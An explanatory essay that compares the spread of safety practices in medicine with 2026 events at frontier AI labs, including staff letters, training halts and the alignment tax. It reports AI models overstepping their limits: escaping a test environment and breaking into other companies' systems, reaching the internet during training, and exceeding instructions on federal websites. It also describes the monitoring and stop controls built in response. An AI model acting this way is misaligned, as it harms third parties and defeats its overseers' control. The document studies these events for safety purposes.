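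## How safety practices spread in medicine

Hospitals record deaths and infections, so medical researchers can check whether a new practice helped patients as well as whether staff adopted it. By contrast, GitHub could count the developers who set up a second login step, but it published no figure for stolen accounts. Most roll-outs of AI safety practices have the same weakness.

### One checklist, two results

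The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items confirm that a task is done, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before surgery. Others make the team talk to each other. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says what might go wrong.

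In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded patients' outcomes for a few months, told each hospital where its practice was weak, trained staff to use the checklist, and then recorded outcomes again. Deaths fell by almost half between the two periods.

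Many health systems adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with surgery in the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
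|---|---|---|
| Hospitals studied | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |
| Evidence of use | Patients who received all six safety steps that researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57% | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations |

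The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance.

### Why Ontario saw no clear benefit

The checklist may never have been as effective as the first study suggested. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes could have affected the results. Staff in the eight hospitals also knew that researchers were studying them, although complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room. At one of the eight, staff already carried out all six tracked steps for 94% of patients. That figure didn't change, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The drop came either from the conversations, which the researchers couldn't measure, or from something other than the checklist.

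*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier estimates that perfect care could prevent far less than half of surgical deaths. Randomised trials are the strongest design available, but by 2019 only one had been published, covering two hospitals. According to the sceptics in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019), a debate between researchers from both studies, the trial found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths.

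Supporters of the checklist mostly blame poor use. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian operating-room staff, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said people marked it complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon explained that a nurse who left it incomplete would have to tell a manager why the operation had gone ahead. Only 51 of the 913 people invited took part, so the interviews can't show how common these problems were. The evidence doesn't come only from the checklist's defenders, since Urbach, who led the Ontario study, also co-authored this one.

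Observers elsewhere also found that hospitals followed the surgical checklist less than they claimed. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, reports in *When checklists work and when they don't* that almost all British hospitals said they had adopted it, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in 9% of cases. Hospitals in Colorado called checklists standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found weaker compliance through direct observation.

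Gawande's other objection is that the Ontario study measured results too soon. In a programme run by the US Veterans Administration, deaths took three months to start falling and then fell every quarter for a year. But the Ontario study left a three-month gap before it began counting, and longer periods gave similar results. The eight-hospital study started counting in the first week. Ontario's measurements could still have come too early if staff across a whole province learn more slowly than those in a few operating rooms with eager leaders.

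Ontario's patients may also have been too safe already for a checklist to help much, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, notes that death and complication rates there before the checklist were similar to those in earlier studies after it. However, 61% of the Ontario operations were on patients who went home the same day, and a fifth were on eyes. Among patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71% died before the checklist and 1.58% afterwards. Their starting death rate was no lower than in the eight hospitals, and the fall was still too small to rule out chance.

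Most likely, the first result was exaggerated and use in Ontario was patchy. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. Gawande is therefore right that the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit, but its results are very hard to reconcile with deaths falling by half across the province.

Places that gave hospitals more help with the checklist report better results. Scotland introduced it over several years, with local champions and continuing support. Deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar trend among patients who didn't have surgery, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The checklist was one part of a national safety programme, so the fall can't be credited to it alone. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary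 programme of coaching and team training, but not in the others. The hospitals that completed it may have been those that would have improved anyway, a criticism that Haynes and Gawande accept in the debate.

Ontario's reported 98% rate of surgical checklist use illustrates the risk of measuring safety by completed forms. Teams can fill in a checklist, like a model card, without having the conversation it was meant to start. The 98% figure couldn't show that teams used the checklist properly, whether or not it works when they do.

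### What Michigan added to its checklist

Intensive care units often give drugs through a central catheter, a tube that ends in or near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood through the catheter, and in the early 2000s such infections may have killed as many as 28,000 intensive-care patients a year in the United States. Five precautions were known to reduce the risk: washing hands, using full sterile coverings, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, not inserting the catheter in the groin, and removing catheters the patient no longer needs.

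Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, describe a programme to get staff to take these precautions in 103 units, nearly all in Michigan. It included a checklist, but also much else:

- Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work. They had coaching, a conference call every two weeks and statewide meetings twice a year.
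- Units put the supplies on one cart, so that nobody had to hunt for them. The organisers also asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine, and 56 of the 67 hospitals did so within six weeks.
- Except in emergencies, staff stopped a colleague who skipped a precaution. This gave nurses a way to halt a doctor who outranked them.
- Teams saw their number of infections every month and their infection rate every quarter.

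The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. In a unit with 150 catheter-days a month, infections would fall from about 14 a year to two or three.

The units had volunteered and chosen their own starting dates, and there was no comparison group, but later research makes the result more credible. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the background trend.

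It is harder to say which part of the programme reduced infections, because Pronovost and colleagues didn't test the parts separately. A 2011 analysis by social scientists and the programme's leaders, recounted in *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*, proposed that units felt pressure to keep up with each other, came to see infections as a problem they could solve, and found their own infection figures hard to ignore. It rejected the popular story that a simple checklist explained the success. The organisers relied mainly on persuasion but sometimes threatened sanctions against units that lagged behind. The proposed explanation is plausible, but it was developed after the programme had succeeded.

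In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a surgeon, stresses that before Michigan hospitals began, each chief executive had to sign a letter promising to meet the team regularly, and teams spent five months on training and data collection. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals reported some special effort or educational programme when they introduced the checklist.

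The programmes also differed in how much authority nurses had. Canadian staff told Gagliardi and colleagues that surgeons were sometimes absent or refused to take part, that some nurses were afraid to speak up, and that skipping the checklist had no consequences. A nurse in that position can record that a check took place but can't make it happen. Nobody has isolated the effect of letting nurses stop a procedure, so the evidence for it is that a successful programme included it and that staff report these problems without it.

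### When England copied the programme

*Matching Michigan* ran in more than 200 English intensive care units from 2009 to 2011. The units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's rate. But units joined the programme in stages, and those still waiting to join improved just as fast as those already taking part. Without this staged design, the programme would have appeared highly successful.

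Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme. One of the 17 transformed its practice in response, five strengthened work they had already begun, and 11 changed little. Several things made England different:

- The precautions were not new, since the health department had promoted them from 2007.
- Some staff saw the programme as one more order from above and suspected that the government would use their data against them.
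- Units met for two training events, and few joined the later calls, so they never formed a community like Michigan's.
- Each unit decided how to collect its own data, whereas Michigan had asked infection-control staff from outside the unit to report infections.

The quality of a unit's data and feedback affected how much it changed, as did its leaders' ability to win colleagues' agreement. This supports Michigan's emphasis on both, though the evidence is observational.

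Government pressure may have caused some of the fall in infections in England. Infections were falling before units joined the programme, after years of compulsory reporting, inspections and targets that many staff resented. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that hospitals can reach good practice by many routes, and a programme that arrives late may add little.

### How monitoring became normal in anaesthesia

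An anaesthetised patient can run short of oxygen before anyone notices. A pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, gives an early warning. American anaesthetists made monitoring routine in the 1980s, motivated by money as well as concern for patients.

Malpractice insurance premiums for Harvard's anaesthesia department were rising fast. *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology* reports that an investigation concluded that continuous monitoring could have avoided most of the problem. Doctors at Harvard's hospitals drew up monitoring standards, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists later promoted them nationally. Leape observes that patients normally suffer nearly all the harm from medical errors, whereas a pilot is on the plane when it crashes. Insurance premiums made anaesthetists bear some of the cost of that harm. The equivalent in the earlier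 example of the two-day test would be raising the engineer's share of the harm.

*Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* describes other influences, including a 1982 television documentary which warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage under anaesthesia. Anaesthetists founded a patient safety organisation, and manufacturers produced oximeters that were easy to use and needed no blood sample, notably the Nellcor N-100. Without a standard, each doctor would have decided whether to use this equipment, though a standard requiring awkward equipment would probably have spread more slowly. The history doesn't show how much each influence contributed.

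Monitoring lasted. Before the eight hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' study introduced the checklist, staff used a pulse oximeter for 94% of patients. They gave antibiotics at the right time to only 56%, and confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud for 54%. An attached oximeter keeps working without anyone having to remember it, whereas the other two steps depend on people acting at the right moment.

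Deaths from anaesthesia have fallen greatly over the decades, but it isn't clear how much of the fall is due to monitoring. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomised trials in which oximeters reduced dangerously low oxygen by 33–67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were too small to settle the matter, because such deaths are extremely rare. The number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual standard of significance, is roughly

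n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the oximeter. If one patient in 10,000 dies and oximeters halve that, each group needs about 470,000 patients. Comparisons over time include far more people, but drugs, training and other equipment improved in the same period. *Patient Safety in Anesthesiology* credits advances in equipment with better control of patients' breathing, and notes that older machines sometimes delivered gas with too little oxygen. Monitoring probably saved lives, since lack of oxygen kills, but nobody can say how many.

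### Where AI differs

Serious AI failures may be as hard to count as deaths from anaesthesia. Suppose that 1% of a company's releases lead to a leak of customer data and that a safety test halves that rate. By the same formula, the company would need about 4,700 releases with the test and 4,700 without it to detect the improvement. Michigan's units had enough infections to learn from within months. An AI team could get similar feedback on common faults, such as wrong refunds, but not on catastrophic failures.

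The team could instead count warning signs, such as how often a tester gets the model to reveal someone else's address, as the oximeter trials counted episodes of low oxygen. People could act on that number, but the company would still have to show that fewer failures in tests mean fewer failures in use. It would also need a fixed definition of failure. Michigan's units used a national definition of a catheter infection and had trained staff to apply it, but Pronovost and colleagues noted that most other areas of patient safety had nothing similar.

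AI systems also change much faster than medical procedures do. Inserting a catheter barely changed during the 18 months of the Michigan study, while an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. If leaks fall after the company adds a new test, the cause may be a new model rather than the test. A test that found faults in the old model may also miss faults in the new one, so a company can't show once that a test works and then rely on it for years.

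England's staged design offers a partial solution. A company with 20 product teams could introduce a new check to five of them at a time, in random order, and compare those teams with the ones still waiting. The same new models would affect both groups, so the comparison could separate the check's effect from the general trend. This design would work for faults common enough to count, and someone outside each team should count them.

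## What happened when frontier lab staff voiced concern

The evidence on frontier labs comes from company announcements, open letters and news stories rather than comparisons set up by researchers. These accounts are most detailed for 2026, when more than 1,200 employees signed a letter about the pace of AI development and OpenAI twice halted some of its training. OpenAI attributes those halts to incidents and test results, and doesn't credit staff pressure.

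### Letters and departures before 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. No lab announced a pause. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Company leaders could support this statement more easily because it didn't ask them to do anything specific.

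Some worried employees left. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had come second to products. OpenAI then disbanded their team, and Leike joined Anthropic, another frontier lab. In June, current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asked companies to let staff criticise them over risk.

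### What the July 2026 letter asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped a closed environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. A week later, lab employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the research.

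The signers in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) argued that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. Despite the headline, they didn't ask for a slowdown to begin, and they promised nothing about their own work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the following day. He also reproduced a comparison by Andrew Trask of the first evening's signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

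| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. The signers from Google include people in its cloud business, but 10,219 is far too few to cover everyone who works at Google. The totals also include salespeople and recruiters.

Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that many of the signers were senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have more power than almost anyone to slow their own labs. Their request for a joint mechanism suggests that they saw competition as the obstacle, which fits the collective-action explanation. But they gave up little by signing, since any sacrifice would come later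 and their rivals would share it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signers and the public comments that seventy of them added. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Jon Wolverton of Google thought competition was making labs minimise their work on catastrophic risks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that the others know. Two labs in the assurance game described earlier need it before either can safely slow down. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved, which they could do without waiting for an answer to the letter.

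OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI development and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Anthropic supported the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was or whether it was time to slow down. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of support for slowing down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt to control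 the pace could do more harm than good.

In an earlier 2026 letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies not to loosen limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating for an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Each company could grant the request without the other's cooperation. Staff can judge the success of such a request by whether their company signs the contract, but it is harder to say what would count as success for "Pacing the Frontier".

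So far the July letter has led mainly to more proposals. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". The same month, OpenAI promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for labs and governments to act together on pacing, with concrete proposals to follow. By late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the letter, had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development.

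### What halted training and releases

Over the same months, labs made several documented changes. The table lists what prompted each one, according to the company.

| 2026 | What changed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI published a framework that explains its safety practices | Rules: California and EU law |
| July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Incident: the Hugging Face break-in |
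| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold | The same incident, and a test result |
| September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October | Incident: a model in training reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test result |
| By November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of a recent model | A need for more security |

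The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be good enough at cyberattacks to count as "Critical", the highest risk level in the company's own rules.

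Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. The test result therefore triggered a requirement that was already in writing, which is how a gate is meant to work.

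The rule may have taken effect too late. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some AI safety experts thought the models behind the break-in might already have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The promise was voluntary, and OpenAI decides when a model has crossed the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them.

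The August pause was also partial, as smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI had selfish reasons for the August pause, because its models had also compromised parts of its own research systems. Most companies would shut down a system that an intruder had entered, regardless of their views on AI risk. The company's own share of the harm had risen sharply, so the pause is weak evidence that a lab will slow down when the danger falls mainly on other people.

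The September halt followed a second escape. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI publishes safety measures for AI in development in three stages* (2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, and staff stopped the work about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

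Public pressure was strong by then. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had called the summer's incidents a warning shot. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September. If that is right, the disclosure can't have caused the pause, though the attention may have made it harder to resume training quickly.

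When training resumed, frontier models trained without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The two and a half hours in September isn't directly comparable because it included the time people took to investigate and decide. KSL also reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

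OpenAI has also begun to require more justification before work proceeds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but the company called that standard an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, divides a model's development into research, internal use and public release. As Nihon Jiji Shimbun explains, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If reviewers rarely withhold approval, teams could start treating the review as paperwork, as happened with some surgical checklists.

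The shelved release has the clearest link to a person who had voiced concern. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Jain had signed the July letter. Her concern may not have changed the decision, since someone less worried might have held the model back on the same results. But her job gave her a test and a standard to act on, which most of the other signers lacked. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

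Much less is known about Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that a spokesperson gave the delay as an example of the company holding back and said it allowed for more security. Mills doesn't say how long the delay lasted or who asked for it.

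The law's effect on practice is also unclear. OpenAI (2026) wrote its May framework to explain how its practices met new legal requirements, and said its older voluntary rules remained the foundation. The announcement doesn't show how much engineering work changed because of the law.

### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping a promise to pause training, whatever other labs did, if a model's dangerous abilities outran the company's safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had described commitments to halt development as a common part of lab policies in 2025. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone, and five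 months later he signed the July letter.

In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The signers objected that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision as part of their case.

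Anthropic's reasoning is sound if labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If they face an assurance game, withdrawing the promise does harm because it gives rivals reason to expect that Anthropic will race too. The company could reply that the promise gave rivals little assurance anyway, because nobody believed it would survive real pressure.

OpenAI's halts complicate the claim that no lab can stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the common view that no single company could slow down without falling behind, but it also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the July incident had forced a pause in training. OpenAI stopped some work twice and remained among the leading labs. But both halts were short and were due to end once the company had made its repairs. Anthropic had promised to pause for as long as its safeguards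 were inadequate, which could put a lab much further behind.

By November some employees thought even the new safeguards weren't enough. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profits ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

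People who talk to a reporter about their fears are unlikely to be typical, and the article can't show how many of their colleagues agree. The companies' replies also don't settle the employees' main disagreement, over whether to keep training stronger models.

### Money, contracts and the law

Lab employees can lose a lot of money if development slows. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff would soon have tens of millions of dollars, or even billions. If an engineer holds $10 million in company shares and a delay for safety lowers their value by 2%, she loses $200,000, a hundred times what the two-day test cost the engineer in the earlier example. Wealth can also make people freer, since someone with millions can afford to be fired. Guggenheim doesn't report how the money affects anyone's judgement, and the Movchan survey is too weak a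 basis for an estimate.

There is better evidence that a lab used equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report.

The "Right to Warn" signers objected to confidentiality terms more generally. According to The Hill, the 13 signers, six of them anonymous, said broad agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They asked labs to stop using agreements that ban criticism over risk. Of the first 1,134 people to sign the July 2026 letter, 267 (24%) were anonymous, even though they were asking the government for something that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The share was higher in 2024 (46%), but those signers were accusing their employers, so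 the drop may not mean that speaking up had become safer.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that this left lab staff exposed, because many of the risks that worried them broke no law. California has since protected some safety staff at frontier labs who report catastrophic dangers. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, but its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This gives staff a channel that doesn't require breaking a contract, though it doesn't help someone who thinks the group itself is wrong.

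Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, can hinder joint action by labs. Stephanie Chan of Google listed it among the obstacles to coordination when she signed the July letter, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised it too. In September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought that safety work need not wait for one. Whether or not the claim is valid, the lawsuit shows that a public call for restraint can bring legal trouble. Antitrust law does not stop a lab from independently delaying its own model, as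 OpenAI did.

### Whether worried people should stay

Many people who fear advanced AI work at frontier labs because they think they can do more good there. They argue that others will build the technology if they don't, and that insiders can see dangers that outsiders can't. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the public would have had no chance to test it. Insiders can also hold back a release and write the rules that apply when a test goes badly.

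To compare staying with leaving, one has to consider who would take the job next. Let r be how much a person reduces the risk, through tests or arguments with managers, and s how much she adds to it by speeding up development. Her replacement would have values r′ and s′. Staying does more good if

r − r′ > s − s′

If the lab could easily hire an equally skilled engineer who wasn't worried, s − s′ would be close to zero, and even a little extra caution on her part would justify staying. If few people could do her job, leaving would slow the lab down, so she would need much more influence over safety to justify staying.

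Critics reply that people who use this argument tend to assume that someone else in their job would do the same harm but not the same good. Both assumptions can be true for someone who runs safety tests, because that job adds little to the speed of development whoever does it. They are less plausible together for someone who improves how models train. Penington commented that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". An engineer with that worry could stop looking for such improvements, or move to safety work, without leaving the company.

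Critics also doubt how much influence insiders have. The staff who told Mills that executives were out of touch had stayed, and still felt unheard. Employing respected safety researchers may also reassure customers, politicians and new recruits about a company that hasn't earned their trust. People who leave can sometimes achieve what insiders can't. In 2024, former employees helped make OpenAI's exit agreements public, and the company changed them.

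Staying at a lab is easier to defend for employees with authority over a test, a standard or a release than for those who mainly help build faster models and influence safety only by signing letters. Most employees probably fall somewhere in between, and they have a financial interest in overestimating their influence. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling a colleague who will remind her.

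### What would have happened without the concern

The July letter is very unlikely to have caused OpenAI's first halt, because Altman was already describing the pause around the day the letter came out. The incident may have helped both to force the company to stop and to persuade more employees to sign. Later changes are harder to explain. Between 21 July and 1 October, OpenAI dealt with the break-in, the letter, the results on Astra, criticism from lawmakers and the second escape. Any of these could have influenced a decision in September, and the decision might have been the same if one of them had not happened.

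The companies also wrote most of the explanations. OpenAI benefits from presenting a halt as its own response to evidence and gains nothing by saying that employees had threatened to resign. The published accounts would probably look the same whether or not staff pressured managers in private.

Concern may also have had its main effect years earlier. People who worried about dangerous models wrote the rule about the Critical level and built the first monitoring systems. Without them, OpenAI might have repaired the fault in July and carried on training. Their influence would then resemble that of the few worried specialists at Google who changed the tools that everyone else had to use. But a company with little interest in AI risk might also have written similar rules to satisfy regulators, or stopped training because a model had broken into the company's own systems.

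Anthropic had about three times OpenAI's share of signers, but OpenAI reported the larger changes. This suggests that a serious incident matters more than the number of worried employees, but Anthropic may have taken more precautions beforehand or disclosed less about its changes. Three companies are too few to show which explanation is right, especially when they read about each other's accidents and hire each other's staff.

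Internal records might show whether OpenAI employees proposed training without internet access before July 2026. If they did and managers refused because of the cost, then worried staff had already supplied the remedy, and OpenAI adopted it because of the incident. If nobody proposed it, the staff probably learned something from the incident that their concern hadn't led them to.

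## Why some alignment techniques are adopted and others are not

Frontier labs routinely train their models on people's preferences, whether or not their staff worry about catastrophe. Few publish evidence that they look inside a model for signs of deception before releasing it. Both practices are alignment techniques, but they differ in the resources they require and in whether a customer would notice if the lab skipped them.

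The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes with aligning a system. In the worst case, according to LessWrong's entry *alignment tax*, it would destroy all of the system's performance, so developers would have to choose between an unaligned system and none. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two approaches to less extreme cases. Developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Reducing the tax can change what developers do even if they don't care about the risk at all, whereas their willingness to accept it depends on how much they care.

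### What a product team would choose

Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and earns $50 million before training costs. Its product team is considering two techniques. Each adds 5% to the training cost and lowers the model's score on a well-known benchmark by one point, which the team expects to reduce earnings by 0.5%. Technique A prevents $2 million of expected harm from accidents, a tenth of which the company would have borne. Technique B doesn't improve safety, but users prefer the answers the model gives with it, which raises earnings by 3%.

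| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training cost | −$500,000 | −$500,000 |
| Earnings lost through the lower score | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Earnings gained from users' preference | 0 | +$1,500,000 |
| Harm to the company prevented | +$200,000 | 0 |
| **Result for the company** | **−$550,000** | **+$750,000** |
| Harm to other people prevented | $1,800,000 | 0 |

A team with no concern about risk would adopt B and reject A. A team would choose A only if it counted each dollar that other people lose as a loss of at least about 31 cents to the company. But if researchers cut A's total cost below $200,000, even an indifferent team would adopt it.

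The tax can differ a lot between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares two small models at a lower and a higher strength of alignment:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost 17 points in maths. A company that sells maths tutoring would probably reject this trade-off, while one that sells a general chatbot might accept it.

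*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) argues that developers can reduce or remove the alignment tax through their choice of model width, architecture and training data. Part of its evidence is that benchmark scores that were negatively correlated in five model families became positively correlated when divided by width. This is weak support, because dividing two sets of scores by the same growing number tends to make them move together even if they are unrelated. The claim about training data is easier to test, since a developer can train the same model on two datasets and compare the results.

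### Training on people's preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers then train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions to score the first model's answers as the first model learns by trial and error.

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Scores fell on some standard tests, such as translation, but the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the extra training.

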